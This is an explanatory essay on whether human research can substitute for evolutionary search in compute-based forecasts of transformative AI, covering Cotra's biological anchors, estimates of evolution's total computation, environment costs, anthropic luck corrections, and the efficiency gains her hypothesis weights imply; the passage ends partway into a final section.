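# Whether human research effort substitutes for evolutionary search in AI compute forecasts

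## What does it mean for research to replace evolutionary search?

Many forecasts predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to build a system of a given power, and when a company or government could afford that much. The first estimate is harder because nobody has built such a system yet, so some forecasters look to biology. Evolution produced general intelligence, and with enough assumptions one can estimate how much computation animal brains performed along the way. The total is enormous, but its relevance to AI depends on how far human researchers, who can think ahead, can replace natural selection, which worked by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years.

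Most of the later debate goes back to Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from AI. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she takes this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the system is built, so she estimates the cost of training a hypothetical single model that is copied and used everywhere.

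### How a compute-based forecast works

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that work together in a fixed pattern. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters each time so that the next answer is slightly better. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky describes this as trial and error on a massive scale, an expensive alternative to writing out instructions by hand. The cost grows with the size of the model and the length of the task it has to practice.

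Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Researchers compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so a gap of 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 1e23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast.

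The forecast compares how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020 with what a developer can afford. The research group Epoch AI, in a visual guide to the report, breaks down what a developer can afford into hardware prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Transformative AI becomes likely around the year when a developer can afford the required training.

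The wait until the required computation is affordable is log(R/A) / log(g) years, where R is the requirement, A is the largest training run affordable today, and g is the factor by which affordable computation grows each year, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was about 10.7-fold. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about 1.8 years at the expected rate and about one year at the actual rate. An error of one order of magnitude is therefore tolerable, but an error of ten, which would shift the date by about 10 to 18 years, is not.

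Earlier forecasters used a simpler method. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s, people such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated how powerful the brain is as a computer, then asked when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She objected that they had estimated the cost of the machine that runs the program but underestimated the cost of finding the program.

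### The outer loop and the inner loop

A child learns to talk within a few years from the speech of the people nearby. The brain that makes this possible evolved over a vast number of generations, as animals with more useful nervous systems left more offspring. The learning within one life is the inner loop, and the search over designs for the learner is the outer loop.

AI development has the same two layers. Researchers choose an architecture (the pattern of connections) and a learning algorithm (the rule for adjusting the parameters), and the model then learns during a training run. Research is the outer loop and the training run is the inner loop.

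The terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" come from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning in which a computer runs both loops. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes the outer loop as tuning a learner's inductive biases, its built-in leanings toward some conclusions over others, so that the inner loop works better, and describes evolution as addressing the same problem. This tuning makes sense only if the learner has limited data, as any animal with a limited lifespan does. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* treats evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that operates over generations. If much of an animal's behavior is innate, then its own experience is only a small part of the data behind that behavior, and an estimate that counts only the computation done while growing up omits the computation evolution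 used to produce what is innate.

In evolution's outer loop, the computation that these forecasts count comes from testing candidates, not from mutation and selection. Each candidate is an animal with a nervous system that runs for as long as the animal lives. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make the same point about evolutionary algorithms, computer searches that vary candidates, keep the better ones and repeat. They note that testing the candidates typically takes the most computation. AI laboratories also use computation for tests when they train small models to see whether ideas work. Research can replace evolutionary search in the sense that a researcher who sees in advance that an idea will fail can reject it without a test, and the researcher's thinking isn't counted in a computation budget.

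Cotra set out six hypotheses about the compute requirement, each tied to a biological quantity, rather than committing to one view of how much human research replaces evolutionary search. Three extrapolate from existing neural networks to one that does about ten times the brain's computation per second. Each of the three multiplies the operations the model performs per second by the seconds in one data point and by the number of data points. They differ in the effective horizon, Cotra's term for how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

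| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | The computation of one human brain from infancy to about age 32 | 1e24 before adjustment, about 1e28 after |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 1e31 |
| Genome anchor | Brain-scale computation, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 |
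| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network that gets feedback after about a year | 1e38 |
| Evolution anchor | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 |

In the conversation with Filan, Cotra explained the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors as differing in who does the outer loop. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers somehow write down a baby's learning algorithm and then only have to run it. Under the evolution anchor, they have to redo the search that produced the algorithm. The genome anchor is about halfway between, since a search has to fill in something the size of a genome but can be as efficient as ordinary machine learning. The long-horizon network anchor also moves part of the outer loop into the training run, because Cotra assumes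 there that training must itself produce some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly.

The lifetime and evolution figures, at the two ends of the table, differ by 17 OOM. The lifetime figure, 1e24 FLOP, assumes that a human brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach peak productivity. The evolution figure, 1e41 FLOP, rests on rough guesses about how many animals have lived and how much computation their neurons performed.

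The dispute is over the size of the efficiency gain over evolution, G, which is the factor by which a method's total computation falls below evolution's for a comparable result. The computation required is then 1e41 / G. If G is 1, AI developers must run the whole outer loop as computation. If G is 1e17, research has replaced the outer loop entirely, and developers need only the computation for one upbringing. The two cases are about 30 years apart at 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, and about 16 at 10.7-fold. These figures assume steady growth, but Epoch AI notes that Cotra expected the trends to flatten, with hardware prices leveling off after falling another 6 orders of magnitude and spending on a training run stopping at 1% of the largest economy's output. Her own model therefore puts the G = 1 case even later.

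### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that engineers can beat evolution has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that researchers will do at least as well as natural selection did, so G is at least 1 and evolution's total compute is an upper bound on the requirement. The strong form is that they will do far better, which lowers the requirement by many orders of magnitude. Shulman distinguishes the two in slides on AI and anthropic reasoning. He argues that evolution having produced a feature limits how difficult the feature can be, while the expectation of a large speedup from intelligent search puts the difficulty for humans well below that limit. He adds that the speedup may vary between problems, so a large gain in vision, for example, would not guarantee the same gain in general reasoning.

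The bound in the weak claim is soft. Cotra gives about a 10% chance that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. She thinks someone could defend 25%, but does not see how anyone would defend 50%. The bound could fail if training methods get stuck where evolution did not, or if the model had to be many orders of magnitude larger than a human brain.

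Karnofsky makes the strong claim, calling the evolution anchor "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. This may well be right, but it depends on the size of G, which can't be inferred from the weak claim. Someone can accept that evolution's total is a ceiling and still think that the true requirement is just below it, at 1e40 FLOP, in which case their forecast would be nearly the same as one based on the evolution anchor.

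### If blind selection could do it

Both claims come from an argument much older than Cotra's report. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) reasoned that evolution and engineering face the same combinatorial problem. The number of ways to combine components grows exponentially with the number of components, so neither process can examine them all. Both instead build parts first, then combine those parts into larger units. By this argument, if evolution built something under this constraint, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. For example, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an airplane.

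This supports only the weak claim. To support the claim about speed, Moravec added that human culture also proceeds by trial and error but guides its trials by predicting how simple situations will turn out, and that civilization has been gaining capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biology did. But he still thought AI needed more computing power. He thought the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and that AI researchers were wasting effort looking for methods that needed little computation and might not exist. He thought they should get the power first and then refine their designs by experiment, as airplane builders had done once they had adequate engines. Moravec, one of the first people to argue from evolution to AI, therefore regarded research effort as a rather slow substitute for computation.

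The philosopher David Chalmers gave a simpler version of the argument, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, humans can probably produce human-level AI before long. The argument is appealing because engineers have foresight and evolution does not.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments based on the fact that evolution produced intelligence. The first is that evolution's success suggests workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. The second is that engineers with fast enough computers could rerun an evolutionary search and get comparable results, which does not depend on their ingenuity. Both arguments assume that the evolution of intelligence was not a fluke. This assumption is harder to check than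 it looks, because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely it happens elsewhere.

The argument from difficulty also depends on a premise about how good engineers are, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution. If we were confident enough in engineers to expect them to solve even problems that blind search could not, the appeal to evolution would add nothing. The rerun argument depends on having enough computing power to simulate evolution. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, so the argument depended on how much computation a cleverer search could save.

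Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much compute would be saved, but wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (OOM). Subtracting 5 OOM from Cotra's evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP leaves 1e36, between her medium- and long-horizon figures, and subtracting 10 leaves 1e31, her short-horizon figure. Subtracting 25 would leave 1e16, about ten seconds of work for one human brain, so a saving that large makes sense only against the much higher totals that Shulman and Bostrom allowed for evolution.

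## How much computation did evolution use, and would repeating it cost more?

Dividing evolution's total computation by an efficiency gain is useful only if the total is about right. Cotra estimated this total by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation all nervous systems performed per second. She writes that she spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of her other hypotheses.

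### From worms to 1e41 FLOP

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first neurons to when animals split off from other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

To estimate how much computation happened in each of those seconds, she started with a count of the wild animals alive at any one time. Most of them are tiny. Nematodes, a phylum of small worms, number between 1e20 and 1e22. Cotra took 1e21 of them and assumed that each performs 1e4 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons) in *C. elegans*, the nematode that biologists know best. All nematodes together then perform 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24, nearly as much. But for most of evolutionary history there were few humans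 or none, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now, so she treats a nematode as the average ancestor. The total is:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

The date barely matters, since even a billion years would only triple the result. The number of worms could raise or lower the result by a factor of ten. The computation per animal could change it much more, because nobody has established how many arithmetic operations are equivalent to a neuron firing. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of the criticisms of Cotra's figure, Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain alone range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s.

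All of this is inner-loop computation, and natural selection uses little more from each life than the number of offspring. If a nematode lives for about 12 days, or 1e6 seconds, then 1e41 FLOP covers 1e31 lives at 1e10 FLOP each. That count is only illustrative, though it falls within the very rough range of 1e30 to 1e40 creatures in Earth's history that Shulman and Bostrom take from the computer scientist Eric Baum. The compute needed for the outer loop depends on how long each test has to last. If a hundredth of a worm's life were enough to judge it, the same 1e31 selection events would take 1e39 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test could need far fewer operations than a lifetime of brain activity.

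Cotra also left out some computation that arguably belongs in the total. Cells processed information before true neurons existed, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She thought these corrections would take too long to work out. She also saw fairly easy ways to improve on evolution, which would lower the computation required. She adjusted for neither the omissions nor the improvements, hoping they would roughly cancel out, and she calls this a fudge.

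### An earlier range

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012, using insects instead of worms. They gave each of the world's 1e19 insects the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 1e24, and added a factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then estimated the compute needed per neuron for several kinds of model. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic model of the cell's electrical behavior takes 1.2 million. Modeling the parts of each neuron separately adds another 3 to 4 OOM, while models that lump many neurons together take 2 to 3 OOM less than the simple one.

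Their estimate of 1e31 to 1e44 is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a computer would need to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. Cotra's 1e41 is a total in FLOP, so comparing the two requires multiplying their range by the roughly 3e7 seconds in a year, which gives 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The low end also seems to contain an error. With 1e25 neurons, the lowest figure of 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and 3e16 seconds (a billion years), the total is 3e41 FLOP, or 1e34 FLOP/s over a one-year run. On those inputs, Cotra's figure is slightly below the bottom of the range.

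The corrected range spans about 10 orders of magnitude, entirely because estimates of the compute needed to simulate a neuron differ. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 1e4 FLOP/s per worm is about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, near the low end of the range. Anyone who thinks a simulation must reproduce each cell's electrical behavior should start from a figure far above 1e41, but a figure close to Cotra's is reasonable if only the neuron's useful function matters. The second view seems more sensible here, because the aim is to build a capable system rather than an accurate copy of a worm.

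### Estimates from energy

Another approach uses energy instead of counting neurons, because computation takes energy and scientists know fairly well how much reaches the Earth. Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. This limit is E = kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, one erasure takes 3e-23 joules. The Earth's energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year is therefore enough for 1e47 erasures a year.

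This is far more than evolution can have used, so Erdil made a series of rough deductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list:

| Reason for the deduction | Size |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 OOM |
| Real physical systems fall well short of the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 OOM |
| Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 OOM |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3 | 2 OOM |

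Erdil arrived at 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The total would be 1e46 if every deduction were at its smallest and 1e43 if every deduction were at its largest. He offered 1e45 as a number big enough to be safe, rather than as a best guess.

To get a tighter upper bound, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human being, on the grounds that a joule in a human yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight, much of which only warms the air or is reflected into space. One version of their estimate divides the energy in a person's daily food by the FLOP that the brain performs in a day. The other counts only the energy that the brain uses. The body uses about 100 watts and the brain about 20, so at 1e15 FLOP/s one FLOP takes about 1e-13 joules by the first method and 2e-14 by the second. They report upper bounds of 2e40 FLOP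 for the body and 6e40 for the brain, just under Cotra's figure, and best guesses about three orders of magnitude lower.

These totals don't follow from the method as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it. Over a billion years, the Earth's energy budget comes to 4e33 joules, enough for 2e47 FLOP at the brain's energy use per FLOP. If Erdil is right that only a hundredth or a thousandth of the energy went into evolution, the answer is between 2e44 and 2e45, which is almost exactly his own. The two estimates agree because his deductions imply between 3e-15 and 3e-13 joules per FLOP, a range that includes the brain's figure. Getting down to 6e40 requires assuming that only about three ten-millionths of the sunlight powered computation, or changing some other input. Ahuja and Schmidt leave those steps to a spreadsheet. Their agreement with Cotra is therefore weak support for 1e41, and 1e45 is the better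 guide to what an energy ceiling implies.

| Estimate | What it prices | Total, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1e21 worm-sized nervous systems | 1e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 1e25 neurons, at prices from abstract to very detailed | 3e38 to 3e51 as published, 3e41 at the low end on their inputs |
| Erdil | The Earth's energy at the Landauer limit, less 11 OOM | 1e45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | The Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human body | At most 2e40 |
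| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | The Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human brain | At most 6e40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt point out another limitation of an energy estimate. It caps the computation that took place on Earth, but the cap doesn't apply to a simulation of evolution, because a computer may need much more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself used.

### Paying for the environment

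Evolution took place in a real physical environment, which didn't have to be computed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that simulating every neuron in history would therefore not be enough to repeat what evolution did. Neurons respond to stimuli, so the computer would also have to simulate what each animal sees and touches. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play Go, for example, its computers had to keep track of the board as well as run the network.

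Sempere didn't know how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve. He compared the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware that performs about 5e11 FLOP/s, with a weather supercomputer that performs 6e16 FLOP/s and models only the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such simulations for a billion years would take 5e27 FLOP for the game and 4e29 FLOP for an atmospheric model on an older, slower machine. Sempere's supercomputer would perform about 2e33 FLOP in that time. All of these figures are tiny compared with 1e41 FLOP, so simulating a single world at these levels of detail would add almost nothing to the total. The environment would add substantially to it only if the world had to be much more detailed, or if each animal needed detailed surroundings of its own.

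Cotra did consider the computation needed to simulate the environment, though her formula has no separate term for it. In a passage that readers quoted when discussing *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* on the Effective Altruism Forum, she argues that supplying text, code and images to a model takes almost no computation, and that for agents that play video games, the agent and the game take similar amounts. She thinks the model would probably still need more computation than the environment even in a rich simulated world, but she is less sure of this.

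One participant in the forum discussion estimated how detailed a simulated environment the evolution figure allows for. If the brains take 1e25 FLOP per simulated second, adding 4e24 for the environment doesn't change the order of magnitude. The Earth's surface is 5e14 square meters, so each square meter gets about 1e10 FLOP/s, and each 10-by-10-meter square gets 1e12, about as much as a high-end graphics card. That could support quite a detailed physical simulation. If each worm needed its own graphics card, the total would rise by about 7 orders of magnitude to 1e48, but the participant doubted that worms matter that much. One card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures would provide enough computation for nearly photorealistic surroundings without noticeably raising the total.

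Sempere replied that dividing the world into squares is awkward when animals and objects move between them, and that it might be hard to keep the world consistent if the simulation computes only the occupied areas. Another participant noted that the compute needed to simulate an environment may not fall as fast as the compute needed to train a model. Forecasters measure algorithmic progress on learning problems, and there is little reason to expect game engines to improve at the same rate. If someone projects the evolution anchor decades ahead, the environment could therefore grow from a negligible share of the compute today to most of it.

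A review by Jennifer Lin, as Ahuja and Schmidt summarize it, adds bodies to the bill. Selection acts on what an animal does, so the simulation needs at least the relevant senses and limbs to connect each brain to its world. Lin doesn't expect this to hold up the development of transformative AI, but she thinks that the simulation could take a significant share of the total cost of a rerun. (She also objects, in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, that nobody knows how to specify the space of designs that the rerun would search.)

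The most extreme figure comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. Natural selection changes DNA, and the brain affects that process only by affecting survival and reproduction, as the heart, the gut and the weather also do. The blogger therefore argues that a true upper bound has to count all of these, starting from molecules. The blogger assumed 1 FLOP/s per atom, 1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people, a factor of a million for the rest of life and the environment, and 1e16 seconds. These multiply to 1e60 FLOP. (The original post has 1e70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo.) Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that 1 FLOP/s is probably far too little for an atom, since each one interacts with its neighbors.

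A simulation of evolution doesn't need to model every atom, even though selection acts on whole organisms. A molecule in a worm's gut affects the evolution of its brain through something much simpler, such as whether the worm digested its food, and a program can represent that with a few numbers. Shulman and Bostrom accept that insisting on complete physical accuracy would make the computing requirement hopelessly large, but they think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. They would design one that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem solving rather than very fast reflexes or a highly tuned visual system. They also consider avoiding simulation by putting the evolving programs into robots, but this would be even slower, because robots living in real time might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

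Evolution's total is appealing as an upper bound because the process worked at least once. A designer who saves compute by replacing the real world with a simpler one is no longer repeating that process, and has to argue separately that the simpler world would also produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt had this problem when they tried to define the least detailed world that would be enough. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because the answer would have depended on their speculation about what evolution could have done without.

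Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%. That seems about right for anyone who treats 1e41 as a loose ceiling. The objection matters more for people who rely on the evolution anchor to argue that transformative AI is likely this century, as Sempere believed some did.

### Too many animals and too much luck in survival

Cotra gives two other differences between nature and a deliberate search that reduce the computation needed. The first is population size. There are 1e21 nematodes because the soil and the sea can feed that many, and she thinks the search probably needed far fewer. Total computation is proportional to the population, so if 1e15 worms would have done as well, it falls to 1e35 FLOP.

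She also argues that natural selection is a poor test of ability. An animal with a slightly better brain may still drown, starve or get eaten before it breeds. Suppose a mutation gives an animal 1% more offspring on average, and chance makes the number of offspring vary by about 100% from one animal to the next. Distinguishing the advantage from chance would then take on the order of 10,000 animals with the mutation and as many without it. In an artificial environment, researchers could test the ability they want directly and under the same conditions each time. Because the number of tests needed grows with the square of the ratio of random variation to advantage, cutting the variation to a tenth would cut the number of tests to about a hundredth.

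Shulman and Bostrom add that most selection was for something other than intelligence. For example, immune systems and parasites have spent a very long time adapting to each other. Better brains also have drawbacks, such as a greater need for food and a slower childhood, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer running an evolutionary algorithm could avoid many of these inefficiencies without understanding how intelligence works.

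It is hard to say what these savings add up to, and Cotra doesn't put a number on hers. But they explain why she gives only about a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, even though her total omits so much. A rerun that copied all of nature's inefficiencies might well take more than 1e41 FLOP, but nobody would have a reason to copy them all.

### Was Earth lucky?

Even an exact count of evolution's computation on Earth wouldn't show how lucky the result was. Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in a million planets with life. If the people on one of those rare planets repeated the whole computation once, they would almost certainly fail. They would need about a million attempts, which would raise the total from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected computation is 1e41 / p FLOP. We can't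 infer p directly from evolution's success on Earth, because anyone estimating p must live on a planet where evolution succeeded.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the objection with a case in which intelligence evolves on only one in 1e1000 planets with life. How strong the objection seems depends on how you reason about your own existence, and the two main rules for doing so disagree. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in those rooms under heads and had only a 1% chance under tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence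 for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, so after you see it, the two are equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption almost entirely removes the objection. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. But the rule is so strong that it could outweigh almost any evidence from biology. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this hard to believe. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we need evidence from Earth's history that the selection effect can't have distorted.

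#### Octopuses and crows

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence. If getting from a simple worm to this level had needed extraordinary luck, we wouldn't expect it to have happened several times.

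These cases don't rule out several kinds of luck. Shulman notes in his slides that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might be the hard one, or that the common ancestor might have happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes are a precedent for the second possibility, since they evolved in many lineages but all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Human-level intelligence appeared only once, which could also be a sign of luck, though Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach it may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by driving their competitors extinct.

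#### The timing of hard steps

The other line of evidence is the timing of evolutionary events. Robin Hanson, an economist, compares evolution to people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We hear only about those who succeed. Some locks would normally take minutes and others many hours. Among the successes, all the hard locks take about the same time on average, because anyone who spent long on one ran out of time. This is true even if one lock would normally take ten hours and another a million years. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on one hard lock.

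In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion. The chance of completing n hard steps within time t grows as t^n, so among planets that succeed, the share that do so as early as the Earth did is (4.5 / 5.6)^n. For seven steps this is about 21%, and for 20 steps about 1%. Evolution therefore probably involved only a few hard steps, and it's unlikely that more than one of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

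Erdil went further, arguing that no correction for luck is necessary if the difficult part of general intelligence is in the transition from apes to humans. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, and that transition took only a small fraction of such a gap, so it can't have been very hard for evolution. He remained unsure about this conclusion.

#### How large a correction?

If a correction is necessary, it may be much smaller than 1 / p. A commenter on Erdil's post, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, argued that running N separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search N times as long. Erdil then worked out the difference in the comments on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He used an estimate from Hanson's model of how often expanding alien civilizations arise, in which intelligence may appear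 on only about one in 1e20 planets. With n hard steps, a search that runs k times as long is k^n times as likely to succeed, so making up for those odds requires k = 10^(20/n). For ten hard steps, evolution would need 100 times as long, a correction of 2 OOM. For six steps, which Ahuja and Schmidt give as Hanson's estimate, the correction is a little over 3 OOM. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's overall conclusion as a correction of at most about 6 OOM, which would raise Cotra's 1e41 to 1e47.

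That limit depends on there having been at least three or four hard steps. With two the correction is 10 OOM, and with one it is the full 20. The timing evidence doesn't rule out one or two, since it is evidence against a large number of hard steps but only weak evidence against a small number. But if there were only one or two, they may well have been the origin of life or of complex cells, and AI developers don't have to repeat either. Luck matters for the evolution anchor only if it came after the first neurons, and the evidence from octopuses and crows covers that period. A correction of 6 OOM therefore looks more like a cautious allowance than a likely value. It would delay the evolution anchor by about 11 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, or about six at the actual rate, both given in the previous section.

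### Evolution's bill and the cost of a rerun

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the evolution anchor often confuse the computation evolution used with the computation people would need to reach human-level intelligence by running an evolutionary search on computers. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation animal brains performed, and forecasters use it as an upper bound on what a rerun would need. Facts about worms and sunlight help estimate how much computation evolution used. Simulating an environment, using smaller populations and running cleaner tests affect only how much a rerun would need. Luck also matters only for the rerun, because evolution used the same amount of computation on Earth whether or not it was lucky.

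The computation evolution used and the computation needed to repeat it can differ enormously, partly because a rerun needn't start at the beginning. Before farming, there were fewer than 1e7 humans. Even at 1e15 FLOP/s each, our ancestors' brains performed at most 2e36 FLOP in the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, about a fifty-thousandth of Cotra's total of 1e41. Nearly all of that total went to tiny animals whose nervous systems changed little. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise suggest that a rerun could skip the long periods in which nothing relevant to intelligence happened, although they found it hard to say which periods those were. A rerun could also start from the equivalent of an ape, but someone would have to build that equivalent first.

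Ahuja and Schmidt also compare the computation evolution used with what AI developers have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals performed that much computation every two seconds. If AI developers got only as much from each FLOP as evolution did, GPT-4 should have been about as capable as what the first animals with neurons evolved in two seconds.

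## How large an advantage over evolution do the forecasts assume?

Cotra's forecast implies an efficiency gain over evolution for each of her six hypotheses, though she doesn't give a single figure. Each hypothesis comes with a number of FLOP, and dividing 1e41 by that number gives the gain needed for the hypothesis to be right. The weight she puts on each hypothesis is therefore the probability she assigns to that gain.

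All six numbers are estimates of what she calls the 2020 training computation requirement, which is how much computation a training run would need with 2020 methods if developers had about two to five years to design it. The definition allows time for design because nobody in 2020 could have started such a run immediately, even with unlimited hardware.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight | Implied gain over evolution |
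|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 5% | 13 OOM |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% | 10 OOM |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 10% | 7.5 OOM |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% | 6.5 OOM |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 15% | 3 OOM |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 10% | 0 OOM |
| More than any of these | No estimate | 10% | Less than 0 |

These medians and weights come from the report itself, and some summaries differ. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists a median of 1e32 and a weight of 15% for the short horizon, and 1e37 and 20% for the long one. Astral Codex Ten puts the evolution anchor at 1e45.

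Cotra's weights add up to 25% on a gain of roughly 10 orders of magnitude or more, and 65% on roughly 6.5 or more. The middle of her distribution falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, so her central estimate is that 2020 methods beat evolution by a factor of about 3 million. She is very uncertain about this, and told Filan that her estimates of the requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude.

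She also told Filan that assigning the weights was the most subjective part of the work and drew almost all of the criticism. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would work, and others thought nothing requiring less compute than evolution would. As a check, she tried weighting all six hypotheses equally, then using only the three neural network hypotheses. Neither change moved the median date much, because the average gain in the table stays similar, at about 6.4 OOM with her weights (leaving out the last row), 6.7 with equal weights and 6.5 with the networks alone. Astral Codex Ten likewise notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The median is robust to the weights, but only because the six numbers happen to be spread evenly around the middle. The chance of transformative AI within five or ten years depends much more on the weights.

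One comparison in the table overstates AI's advantage, because the requirement covers only the final training run, while evolution's 1e41 FLOP covers every trial. Cotra thought a whole AI project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and that this would fall to perhaps 2 to 10 times. Even if all the extra money went to experiments, counting them would reduce the gains by only one or two orders of magnitude.

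### Where the gain comes from

The three neural-network hypotheses use the same kind of network and the same training method. They differ only in the effective horizon, which is how long it takes to get useful feedback, so a better search algorithm can't explain the 7 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest compute estimates.

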